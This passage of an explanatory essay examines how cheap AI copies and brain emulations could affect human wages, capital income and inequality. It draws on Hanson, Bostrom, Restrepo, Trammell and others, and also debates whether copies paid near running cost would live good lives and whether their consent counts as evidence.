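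Bostrom's alternative is for parents to pay for their offspring from their own money. A family with $1 million can give each copy $10,000 if it makes 100, or $100,000 if it makes ten. Copying a lot makes a family's own members poorer but takes nothing from families that copy less. Some copies could then stay rich for a long time, even if most were poor.

A government could make this a rule by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it, say, $17,520, which would earn the copy 20 cents an hour at 10% interest. But the gift might not raise the copy's income. With the interest, the copy can live on take-home pay of 80 cents an hour, so if its work sells for $1.00, the copier can take the other 20 cents as a return on the gift. The copy then has $1.00 an hour to live on, as before, and the gift is in effect a loan.

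The law could ban copiers from taking any part of a copy's pay. People would then have little financial reason to make copies, and most new copies would come from those who wanted them for their own sake, as parents want children. There would be fewer copies, and their pay would be higher. But an employer who needed workers could pay the copier a separate fee for making them. And if a company can train an AI system to hand over its wages willingly, as Assadi suggests, it could use that training to get around the ban.

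## What would happen to human wages?

The price of a copy's work limits what people can earn for the same work, whether a company, a family or the copy itself collects the money. Suppose a person takes an hour to check a contract, and a copy that costs $1 an hour to run takes half an hour. If copies sell at running cost, an employer can get the contract checked for $0.50 and has no reason to pay the person more. If copies sell for twice their running cost, the limit rises to $1.00, so people who compete with copies benefit when copies sell above running cost.

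### Could a person live on the ceiling wage?

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day per person, in dollars that adjust for price differences between countries. This is the typical national poverty line in low-income countries, and about 838 million people lived below it in 2022. The bank also uses lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day, which are typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need these hourly wages to reach each line:

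| Poverty line per person | To support one person | To support a family of four |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 a day | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| $4.20 a day | $0.77 | $3.07 |
| $8.30 a day | $1.51 | $6.06 |

A person earning $0.50 an hour would fall just short of the lowest poverty line, even with no one else to support. At $1.00 an hour, they could keep themselves above the middle line but could not support a family at the lowest one.

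This comparison assumes that food and housing cost what they do now, but copies would make many goods cheaper. Suppose a day's basket of goods costs $3.00, of which $2.70 pays for labor and $0.30 for land. Someone who earns $30 an hour can buy it with six minutes' pay. If copies then do all the work for a sixtieth of the old price, the labor costs 4.5 cents and the whole basket about 35 cents. But the person's wage also falls to $0.50 an hour, so the basket takes 41 minutes to earn. If copies also want the land and drive its rent up tenfold, the basket takes about six hours to earn.

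If the basket needed no land, its price would fall sixty-fold along with the wage, and the person would be no worse off. Much of the disagreement about human wages is therefore about how much of the basket depends on land, energy and other things that copies can't make more of.

### Agents as a way of using compute

Since copies cost almost nothing to make, it is tempting to treat AI agents as an unlimited supply of workers who will drive wages to zero. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that agents are better understood as a technology that turns compute into work. Their numbers depend on the supply of compute, which chip factories, electricity, water, land and politics all limit. On tasks that agents and people do equally well, this gives:

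highest human wage = λ × k × r_c

Here r_c is the rent for one chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours an agent uses per hour of work, and λ is the number of agent hours that match one human hour. For the one-dollar copy, k × r_c is $1.00 and λ is 0.5, so the highest wage is $0.50. If people and agents both do the task, they must cost the same for the same amount of work, because otherwise employers would switch to the cheaper one.

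Zhu's illustration uses chip rents of $2 to $5 an hour from 2024 and 2025. The wage ceiling is $0.05 an hour if a small model is enough and one agent hour does the work of two human hours. It is $10 an hour if the task needs a frontier model, chips are expensive and one human hour does the work of two agent hours. Both figures depend on assumed values of k and λ and apply only to tasks that an agent can take over. Zhu's example is a junior paralegal who extracts clauses and writes summaries. Paralegals still earn far more than either ceiling, which suggests that their jobs also include tasks that agents don't yet do alone, or that employers are slow to switch.

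Scarce chips raise the ceiling on human wages. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in rents for Nvidia's H100 chip. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, one provider's price per chip-hour rose from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 in October 2026. But if the compute needed for a task falls nine-fold a year, the slow end of the range Epoch AI found for AI prices, a price rise of a third keeps the ceiling higher for only about seven weeks.

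People can earn more than the ceiling if agents are only an imperfect replacement for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when employers can easily swap one kind of worker for another. If an hour of either kind of work matters equally to output, Zhu's formula becomes:

human wage ÷ cost of an agent hour = (agent hours ÷ human hours)^(1/σ)

Suppose agents work 100 hours for every human hour and cost $1.00 an hour. The human wage is $10.00 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between agents and people, is 2, but only about $1.58 if σ is 10. With 10,000 agent hours per human hour, the wage is $100 if σ is 2 and about $2.51 if σ is 10. More copies can therefore raise human wages if they are imperfect substitutes for people.

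### What an hour of human work saves

In Restrepo's economy, as mentioned earlier, wages settle at the value of the computing that could do the same work. The simplest derivation covers only work that the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing food and energy, and has five steps:

1. Either people or compute can do each task. Write α for the compute it takes to replace one hour of human work.
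2. A person who works for an hour frees α units of compute for something else.
3. The economy's total resources are therefore Q, its stock of compute, plus α for every hour that people work.
4. If doubling all resources doubles output, then output = A × (Q + α × human hours), where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds.
5. The wage is the output that one more human hour adds, which is A × α.

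People earn the most at whatever work takes the most compute to replace, even if the work looks simple. Suppose the compute that runs the one-dollar copy for an hour adds $1.00 of output. If a copy can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in half an hour, the bookkeeper earns $0.50 an hour. If the bookkeeper can also repair stone walls, and a copy controlling a robot would need 12 hours to do an hour's repairs, they can earn $12.00 an hour instead.

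Before this point, compute and human work make each other more valuable, so more computers raise wages. Afterwards, another data centre still raises output but no longer makes human work more valuable. The wall repairer's pay stays at $12.00, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows.

That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, computing would have to grow between 100,000-fold and 10 million-fold before it earned as much as 10 billion people. AI systems that need less computing than a brain would reach that point sooner. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, at which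 point labour's share of income would be close to zero.

He nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. The value of what they produced there would equal their old wages. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would raise total output. But in competitive markets no such move can raise output, so their wages outside must be at least as high as their old ones.

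The result applies to workers as a whole, so some could still lose badly. Suppose 50 translators earn $40 an hour and 50 roofers earn $20. If AI cuts the translators' pay to $1 and scarcity raises the roofers' pay to $60, total pay rises from $3,000 to $3,050 an hour, even though the translators lose nearly all of theirs.

It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone need farmland, they have to outbid data centres and solar farms for it. Restrepo notes that the total of wages and land rents would still not fall, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land. He thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

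### When more machines raise or lower wages

According to Trammell, the effect on wages depends on the structure of the economy. In almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall. The table gives the wage in three of his examples, for one worker and a growing amount of capital, which here includes robots and computers.

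| Amount of capital | Capital replaces people imperfectly | Capital replaces people perfectly | Perfect replacement, but crowding reduces returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Output formula | (√K + √L)² | K + L | √(K + L) |

In the column for imperfect replacement, the wage rises about 50-fold while labour's share of output falls from 50% to 1%. With perfect replacement, the wage stays constant, and we can't tell from theory alone whether it is high or low. In one of Trammell's examples, people and robots both need equipment, and the wage depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. If equipment receives a third of output, the human wage doubles when robots take eight times as much capital to build.

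Wages reliably fall in the crowded economy, where land and other natural resources limit output, as in the earlier equation with b = 0.5. Trammell thinks this effect is weak for now. Barnett, who used an equation of that kind, commented under the post that he and Trammell had named almost the same conditions. Barnett finds the conditions under which wages would eventually fall below subsistence fairly plausible.

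Barnett also rejects the idea that comparative advantage guarantees a decent wage. Trade theory implies that people and AI systems produce the most when each does what it is relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything, but not that a person's pay for that work will buy enough food.

Hanson's early growth model includes crowding, so in its main example, doubling the number of workers, computers and everything else that people can produce raises output by only about 70%. He assumed diminishing returns partly to keep growth steady, and he acknowledges that growth theorists often favour constant or increasing returns. In his model, wages rise with the economy as long as computers do few jobs. Once machines fill most jobs, human wages halve every two years along with computer prices. A wage of $30 an hour would then fall to $0.50 in about 12 years, and Hanson notes that wages could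 fall below human subsistence if machines need less to keep running.

Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land, one he thinks economists often overlook. Capital can work alongside people, like a tractor, or alone, like a robot factory. If robot factories become very profitable, investors stop buying tractors and people are left with few tools. Suppose a third of the output that people make with tools goes to the tools' owners. If capital working alone becomes four times as productive and the tools don't improve, the human wage halves. The wage stays steady if the technology that helps people improves half as fast as the technology that works without them.

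This mechanism makes Trammell more pessimistic than his table suggests. Land matters more over the very long run, when a vast economy has used up the cheap sites and energy, but investors could move their money away from human workplaces within a few years.

### The race between automation and capital

Machines have replaced workers for two centuries while wages rose. Railways needed fewer wagon drivers, for example, but cheaper transport increased freight so much that they needed many workers of their own. Total work did not fall, because people still had to run the machines and could move into new trades.

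Autor and Kausik (2026) find in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation can raise wages even while it reduces labour's share of output. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that labour's share in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries is still above the level that would maximize wages, so more automation should raise wages there.

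That evidence comes from economies where people still did much of the work, and it may not hold close to full automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the economy as a large set of tasks that all need doing. Machines can take over the simplest tasks first, and people crowd into the rest. Suppose there are 10 units of capital for every unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of a task it can perform:

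| Share of tasks that machines can do | Capital per unit of automated tasks | Labour per unit of remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 |

When 50% of tasks are automated, labour is scarce for the tasks that still need it, and workers earn a high wage. At 91%, workers have so few tasks left that an extra hour of labour is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, the total wage bill falls by about 85% as automation rises from roughly 83% to 91% of tasks. Wages therefore collapse well before machines can do everything, unless investors add capital fast enough to make labour scarce again.

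They simulate this race in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Human wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, while some stay out of reach | Collapse, then start growing again around year nine |

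How far wages would fall is less certain than whether they would fall. Korinek and Suh extend a model of today's economy to the point where machines replace people perfectly. Trammell objects that many equally good ways to extend it lead to very different final wages. He says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies the one the paper uses.

Land also affects wages in this model. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals and other fixed resources receive 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automated research has the opposite effect because it makes every worker more productive, and it could start wages growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

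*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* also tests a policy of slowing automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government has no reason to intervene until year 14. After that, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country gives up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) argues that labour income in the last stage depends on whether the tasks left to people shrink faster than technology makes people better at them. If the remaining human tasks halve every year, a worker who becomes 50% more productive each year is not improving fast enough to make up for the lost tasks.

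### Work that copies would leave to people

Some work could stay with people because computing is too valuable to spend on it. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and live performance as examples. Suppose a copy would need 10 hours, costing $10.00 in total, to do what a potter does in one hour, and customers will pay only $6.00 for that work. Nobody uses a copy, and the potter keeps the job at $6.00 an hour. But the high cost of using a copy protects the job more than the wage, because a copy would be worth using if the potter's pay rose above $10.00 an hour.

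People could also earn temporary premiums while copies learn their trades. Restrepo finds that wages change gradually if AI systems can already do the work but compute is scarce. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't ready, workers whose skills can't be copied yet earn large premiums, and their pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks.

A copy can't replace a human worker when customers want a human to do the work. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, Trammell gives the example of a concert whose audience wants human musicians, however well robots play. He shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share of spending high. In his numerical example, machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services can add at most one. The supply of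 human services stays fixed at one unit per person.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

As people own more machine-made goods, each additional one is worth less to them, while a concert ticket is worth as much as before.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because companies keep inventing new things for people to want. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, though the company could choose how much of it to sell. Human services also take up customers' time, so someone with much better entertainment at home might skip even a free concert. Human services would also compete with other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts.

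He concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero, but a tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of the country's output. If output grew 100-fold and that share held at 0.6%, these workers would together earn about 60% of today's output, roughly what all American workers receive now.

Hanson's growth model also allows for people who want to be served by other people. If such services keep 5% of output after machines take over, wages double about every 28 months. All labour received 25% of output before the takeover, so a sudden fall to 5% would cut wages to a fifth, but growth at that pace would make up the loss in about five and a half years.

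It is hard to predict from what people say today how strongly they will insist on a human. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical team because it lacked a human touch. He suggests assuming that a large amount of compute could make up for the missing human touch, in which case the ceiling on wages returns at a higher level. Korinek and Suh expect people to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, but note that this could become hard to defend if AI judges proved fairer.

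The workers who provide human contact may not receive the extra money either. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes work that depends on a person's presence, such as therapy, from goods like handmade ceramics, whose buyers value the maker's effort. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the care work that requires presence. If human care became a luxury, its price could rise without the money reaching the people who provide it now. For example, an agency that employs carers could keep the difference, much as the owner of a copy keeps what it earns above its running cost.

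### Living on capital instead of wages

A fall in wages makes people poorer only if wages are most of what they live on. The owner of the one-dollar copy's machine earns $1,752 a year in interest, or $4.80 a day, while someone who works 2,000 hours at the $0.50 ceiling earns $1,000. Two and a half machines, costing $43,800, would keep a family of four at the $3.00-a-day line without anyone working.

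Faster growth would reduce the savings needed. At 10% interest, one person needs $10,950 to receive $3.00 a day. At 45%, the economy's growth rate in Hanson's model with machine workers, they would need only $2,433. But someone who spends all of that interest has the same savings next year, while the economy is 45% larger. If farmland rents rise with the economy, their income soon buys less food.

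Hanson finds that people's incomes could rise rapidly while their wages fell, if they kept a constant fraction of all capital. They would also work less, since an hour's pay would be tiny compared with their other income. Those who still wanted to work could accept wages below subsistence because they would not need to live on them, which would make things harder for anyone who depended on wages.

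In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off. They compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if full automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

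The amounts are plausible if there are enough copies. With 1,000 copies at work for every person, a tax of one cent per copy-hour would raise $10 an hour per person, or $87,600 a year. The tax would add only 1% to the price of a copy that costs $1 an hour, so operators would have little reason to hide copies or move them abroad.

Whether people would receive the money is a separate question. Barnett and his co-authors argue that rich countries have spent a growing share of output on pensions, health care and welfare for a century, even though the rich would have preferred lower taxes. They run Mechanize, Assadi's employer, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Past welfare states also relied on workers who paid taxes and could go on strike. After automation, people could still vote, but they could no longer stop the economy by striking. On the other hand, Trammell points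 out that governments could tax robots heavily without discouraging them from working.

*Life after work* accepts that people with almost no capital might starve, but considers the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. That reassurance doesn't cover most of the world's poor. Qatar's citizens share the income from their country's gas, while its migrant workers live on wages, and many send money home. If copies replaced those migrants, their families would lose that money and have no claim on Qatar's pensions. A country whose people own few machines and whose government taxes few companies would be in the same position unless richer countries chose to share.

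Ownership could also become more concentrated. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that rising wages used to limit inequality because investment in tools made the workers who used them more valuable. They forecast that once machines can operate without workers, those who save most and invest best will pull further ahead, and inequality will keep increasing.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht scrutinises the claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A country that taxed capital heavily on its own could lose that capital to its neighbours, so the second claim matters most where governments can't agree on a tax.

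Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition under which all income would go to the owners of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income. Restrepo's alternative is to treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share its returns. If each person held a claim on ten one-dollar machines, the interest would bring them $17,520 a year, whatever happened to their wages.

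## Would workers paid near running cost live well?

A person whose wage falls to the cost of staying alive may go hungry and can't afford a doctor. A copy doesn't need food or catch diseases, so being paid only its running cost need not make it miserable in the same way. It would have almost no savings and little free time, but how it felt while it worked would depend mainly on who controlled its mind.

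### Hanson's case for a decent life

Hanson thinks most emulated people would be glad to exist. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he describes them working and playing in beautiful virtual worlds without grime, illness or intense hunger, cold or pain. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that such surroundings could be cheap, and imagines emulations working in mountaintop palaces or beside a blue lagoon.

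Workers paid near running cost would work long hours, perhaps 12 a day by Hanson's estimate. If an emulation costs $1.00 an hour to run around the clock, it has to earn $2.00 for each hour it works to cover that cost. The cost of running it while it rests counts as running cost if it needs the rest to work well.

Hanson expects copying to favour people who don't mind this. He expects most emulations to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. He describes these people as workaholics who love their jobs and compares them with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Each copy would remember agreeing to the purpose it was made for. In his 1994 essay, Hanson adds that values would evolve until most uploads wanted to live even if life was hard or short. Low pay would also bring little shame, because nearly everyone would be poor.

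Hanson also notes that near-subsistence income was normal for almost all animals that ever lived and almost all humans until a few centuries ago. Caplan, on Econlib, thinks hearing this would make middle-class American parents feel worse about a child destined for a subsistence wage. Hanson later answered there that a fact can be worth remembering without being a reason not to worry. The comparison shows how common low incomes have been, but we would also need to know whether those lives were good.

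### How happy are very poor people?

Survey data give some idea. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty don't think those with very little enjoy life as much as richer people do.

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, in brothels or on the streets. On average, these people rated their lives as a whole slightly negatively but rated particular parts of them positively. The two psychologists suggest that strong family and social ties may explain why people were more satisfied than outsiders might expect.

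An experiment in Kenya shows that money itself improves well-being. *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2016) compares randomly chosen poor households that received cash from a charity with similar households that received nothing. Recipients reported greater happiness and life satisfaction, and less stress. Each difference was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

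This evidence suggests that poverty makes people unhappy, but it applies poorly to copies. Poor households spend extra money on food, medicine and roofs, none of which a copy needs. A copy at running cost could be much happier than a person with the same margin if hunger and illness cause most of the unhappiness, but it would be no better off if the main cause is lack of time, security or control. The Calcutta interviews suggest that companionship matters as well. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, which would work, socialize and retire together, so many emulations would at least have friends.

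### What would a few extra cents buy?

Free time is the most obvious thing a higher margin buys. The emulation that works best with 12 hours of rest needs $2.00 for each working hour. If its pay rises and it spends the whole gain on working less, while doing the same amount of work per hour, its day changes as follows.

| Income margin | Pay per working hour | Work needed per day | Extra free time |
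|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 12 hours | none |
| 1.04 | $2.08 | about 11.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 1.2 | $2.40 | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | $4.00 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | $8.00 | 3 hours | 9 hours |

The margin of 4 would allow a life that few people have ever had, and the margin of 1.04 would allow a longer lunch.

A copy could retire on small savings by running slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a copy that normally costs one dollar an hour would cost $8.76 a year, so $87.60 in savings at 10% interest would support it indefinitely. A copy that saves four cents an hour would have that much after three months. But it would then take about 19 years to experience one week, and Hanson notes that its life could last only as long as the civilization around it stayed stable. Slate Star Codex jokes that somebody would bomb the data centre before the retired copy had experienced more than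 a few minutes.

The same review describes a way for one copy to retire in comfort. If 1,000 copies each save $87.60 and pool the money, the interest comes to $8,760 a year, enough to run one of them at full speed forever. The copies draw lots to decide which one retires, and the other 999 end.

It is less clear whether low pay shortens copies' lives. Hanson expects that at any moment most emulations will be "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for a short task and that end or retire afterwards. As shown earlier, using spurs cuts employers' costs by a factor of two or three because they don't pay for the copies' rest. Storing a spur's file would cost almost nothing, so nobody would need to delete it for lack of money. But running it for another day costs $24, which a spur with no job couldn't pay.

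Hanson expects emulations to see such an ending as little worse than forgetting. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's eleventh chapter, instead describes turning off a copy as in a sense killing a person. On that view, an office that uses 1,000 spurs a day ends 365,000 lives a year, and paying workers further above running cost would help only if it led employers or copies to stop using spurs.

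Giving workers memories of rest could take little computing time, because many copies can share the memory of one emulation's rest. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation that spends every day on holiday and makes 1,000 copies of itself each morning. The copies work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Each copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure, and may work cheerfully because of it, but 99.9% of the emulations are at work at any given moment. Hanson's claim that most emulations would remember plenty of recent leisure therefore doesn't imply that most of their hours would be leisurely.

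Some comforts hardly depend on how far pay exceeds running cost. Freedom from disease costs nothing extra, and pleasant scenery costs little. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reader objected that copies who ignored their surroundings would outcompete those who enjoyed them. Hanson replied that the surroundings could be luxurious as long as they weren't distracting.

### Which mood would employers choose?

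Bostrom thinks we can infer little about how an emulation would feel from its living conditions, because engineers could adjust its mood directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In an unregulated market, the owners of capital would choose whatever mood made emulations most productive.

Surveys of human happiness that Bostrom cites offer mild encouragement. People rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and they average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1 that weighs good feelings against bad ones. If moderate happiness helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, it might also help emulations work. But Bostrom points out that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit emulations doing office work. Cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled health and good standing to others, in which case people are happier than efficient work requires.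 Careful, anxious attention might be better for most jobs.

He then imagines the worst case as running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles and no break until death, more than 49 years away. He also describes the opposite possibility, in which joyful eagerness is the best state for most work and the economy of emulations is close to paradise. He doesn't claim to know which is right.

A small difference in productivity could determine whether employers choose happy or unhappy workers. Suppose an anxious copy completes one task an hour, a cheerful copy completes 0.97, and each costs $1.00 an hour to run. A task then costs $1.00 from the anxious copy and about $1.03 from the cheerful one. Employers would choose the anxious copy to save three cents a task, however unhappy it is, because its unhappiness doesn't affect the price. If the cheerful copy completed 1.03 tasks an hour instead, even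 an owner who cared nothing for its welfare would choose it.

A small margin could matter more than the table of free time suggests. A free copy from the best family in a trade, with the 3.4% lead described earlier, could choose to be cheerful and still complete 1.003 tasks an hour, just enough to cover its running cost. If cheerfulness reduced output by 10%, that lead would be too small. A copy that somebody else owns doesn't have this choice, however large the margin.

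Hanson is more optimistic because productive people tend to be happier. This is weak evidence, since people who do well at work also receive money and praise, which could explain their happiness. He also expects employers to replace depressed or lovesick emulations with versions saved before the trouble began. That would keep long-lasting misery out of the workforce, although the unhappy copy would end instead of recovering.

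The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, argues in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that hard competition between minds that can edit themselves and one another would strip away everything unproductive, including love, family, art and hobbies. His later review of Hanson's book describes two ways this could begin. Employers could give every copy a permanent simulated stimulant to keep its attention on the task, and they could also control the reward centres of its brain. A copy that controlled its own reward centres could feel pleasure whenever it liked and would hardly need leisure, but he thinks that if its boss controlled them, it would be worse off than a slave.

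A boss with such a switch might use it generously, and the copies would then feel intense pleasure all day. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would have to conclude that they were living well. Alexander would disagree, because he values things such as friendship and curiosity that these copies would have lost.

### Would fear work better than comfort?

Caplan doubts that owners would provide even the comforts that cost nothing. If hunger and exhaustion are optional for an emulation, an owner can threaten to switch them on. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it motivates people badly. Caplan replies that employees today can quit, and argues that fear of execution made Stalin's nuclear physicists, who could not quit, work hard and succeed quickly at a very complex job.

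Caplan accepts that slave owners often mixed rewards with threats, and attributes this to their poor information. If an owner swore to execute every worker below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill nine in ten of them. Caplan thinks owners of copies could avoid this by first running the tests described earlier.

The physicists are one case, and Stalin also gave his successful scientists money, housing and honours. Fenoaltea's evidence on the history of slavery supports Hanson where work is complex. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Oarsman Pay Parable* adds that slaves in towns and households received fewer beatings than field slaves.

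Caplan also expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workers with little personal life who serve without complaint. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them. If he is right, owners who can find docile minds have little reason to use torture, which weakens his argument that they would rely on terror. The copies might then be content, though with much less personality than most people.

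Hanson rejects the idea that such workers would be the best ones. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research on productivity that pointed that way. Their dispute leaves several combinations of pay and welfare open:

| Worker | Income margin | Who gets the surplus | Likely welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
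| Free emulation that loves its work | 1 | Nobody | Good |
| Free emulation that loves its work | 4 | The emulation | Very good |
| Owned emulation that works under threat | 4 | Its owner | Bad |
| Free emulation that hates its work and has large debts | 4 | Its lender | Bad |
| AI system without feelings | 1 or 4 | Its owner | None |

### Why is consent weak evidence?

To judge whether copies live well, Hanson relies heavily on their own answers. In his 1994 essay, an upload agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living. But selection can lead uploads to agree whether or not the copy's life is good.

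Suppose that a life at running cost is slightly bad for everyone, with a value of −1, where 0 is no better or worse than never existing. Employers ask 1,000 people whether they would accept such a life. Their estimates of its value follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 1, so about 160 of them mistakenly think the life would be worth living. Employers copy those 160, and soon there are billions of copies who all agreed to a life that is bad for them.

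If the life had a value of +1 instead, about 840 of the 1,000 would accept, and every copy would again come from someone who agreed. We therefore can't use the copies' unanimous consent to distinguish the two cases. The share of the original 1,000 who accepted would be much better evidence. Reports from copies who had lived the life would help too, unless their makers had also selected or edited them to be satisfied with it.

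Consent also comes from the person being copied, while the copy lives with the result. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18* thinks some people would agree to copying with almost no guarantees because they wouldn't think of the copy as themselves. According to the summary in that post, Bostrom worries that digital minds may resemble slaves and that selection will favour those who like living that way.

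Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, treat consent as necessary but unreliable. They say that nobody should use an AI system capable of informed consent without getting its consent. They also warn that a single unusually compliant mind could copy itself many times, creating an enormous exploited underclass, and that makers could engineer a mind to consent to misery. They conclude that it is wrong to create a mind that will probably be miserable, even if that mind approves of having been created.

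### Could a rich economy have nobody in it?

Bostrom worries most that the workers would eventually feel nothing. Pleasure and pain motivate animals, but an artificial worker might do better with an explicit goal and a way of calculating how to reach it. Even if the first copies were conscious emulations, competition could favour one small change after another until the workers no longer resembled human minds. He calls the possible result "a Disneyland with no children", an economy full of advanced technology with no one to enjoy it.

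In a comment on Econlib, Hanson answered a reader who expected engineers to remove self-awareness from emulations. He said nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be cut out while the rest kept working. This makes quick removal unlikely, though gradual replacement would not require finding such a part.

It is unclear whether today's AI systems have any welfare. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, but that it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed 14 features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features.

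Developers have begun to run their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks when it had a choice and showed signs of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful material. That August, the company gave the model the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but said it was highly uncertain whether the model had any moral status. The test results show preferences in the sense of steady patterns of choice, which a system could have without feeling anything.

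A model's statements about itself are harder to use as evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept, such as loudness, into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some of a model's statements about its own states therefore depend on those states, but most attempts failed, and noticing a pattern is different from suffering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the model estimated its chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%. The model learned to talk about consciousness from human writing, and its developer's training shaped how it describes itself, so its estimate is weak evidence about whether it feels anything.

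These systems currently receive no pay, so pay doesn't affect their welfare. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could preserve the files of early AI systems, so that a richer and better-informed society could restart them and compensate them if they turn out to have been owed something. This back pay wouldn't raise running costs.

### Many modest lives or fewer rich ones?

If copies do have welfare, low pay also raises the question of whether to support many poor copies or fewer rich ones with the same resources. An economy that spends $1 trillion an hour on its copies can support a trillion at $1.00 an hour each or 250 billion at $4.00. If welfare is measured in points per hour, with 0 for an hour that is neither good nor bad, and each rich copy has 8 points, the rich copies have 2 trillion points in total.

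| Welfare of each $1.00 copy | Total for the trillion copies | Larger total | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 trillion | The trillion poor copies | The rich copies |
| 1 | 1 trillion | The rich copies | The rich copies |
| −1 | −1 trillion | The rich copies | The rich copies |

According to the total view in ethics, the better world is the one with the larger sum of welfare. The average view instead compares welfare per individual. Under the total view, the poor copies win only if each has more than a quarter of a rich copy's welfare, because each uses a quarter of the money:

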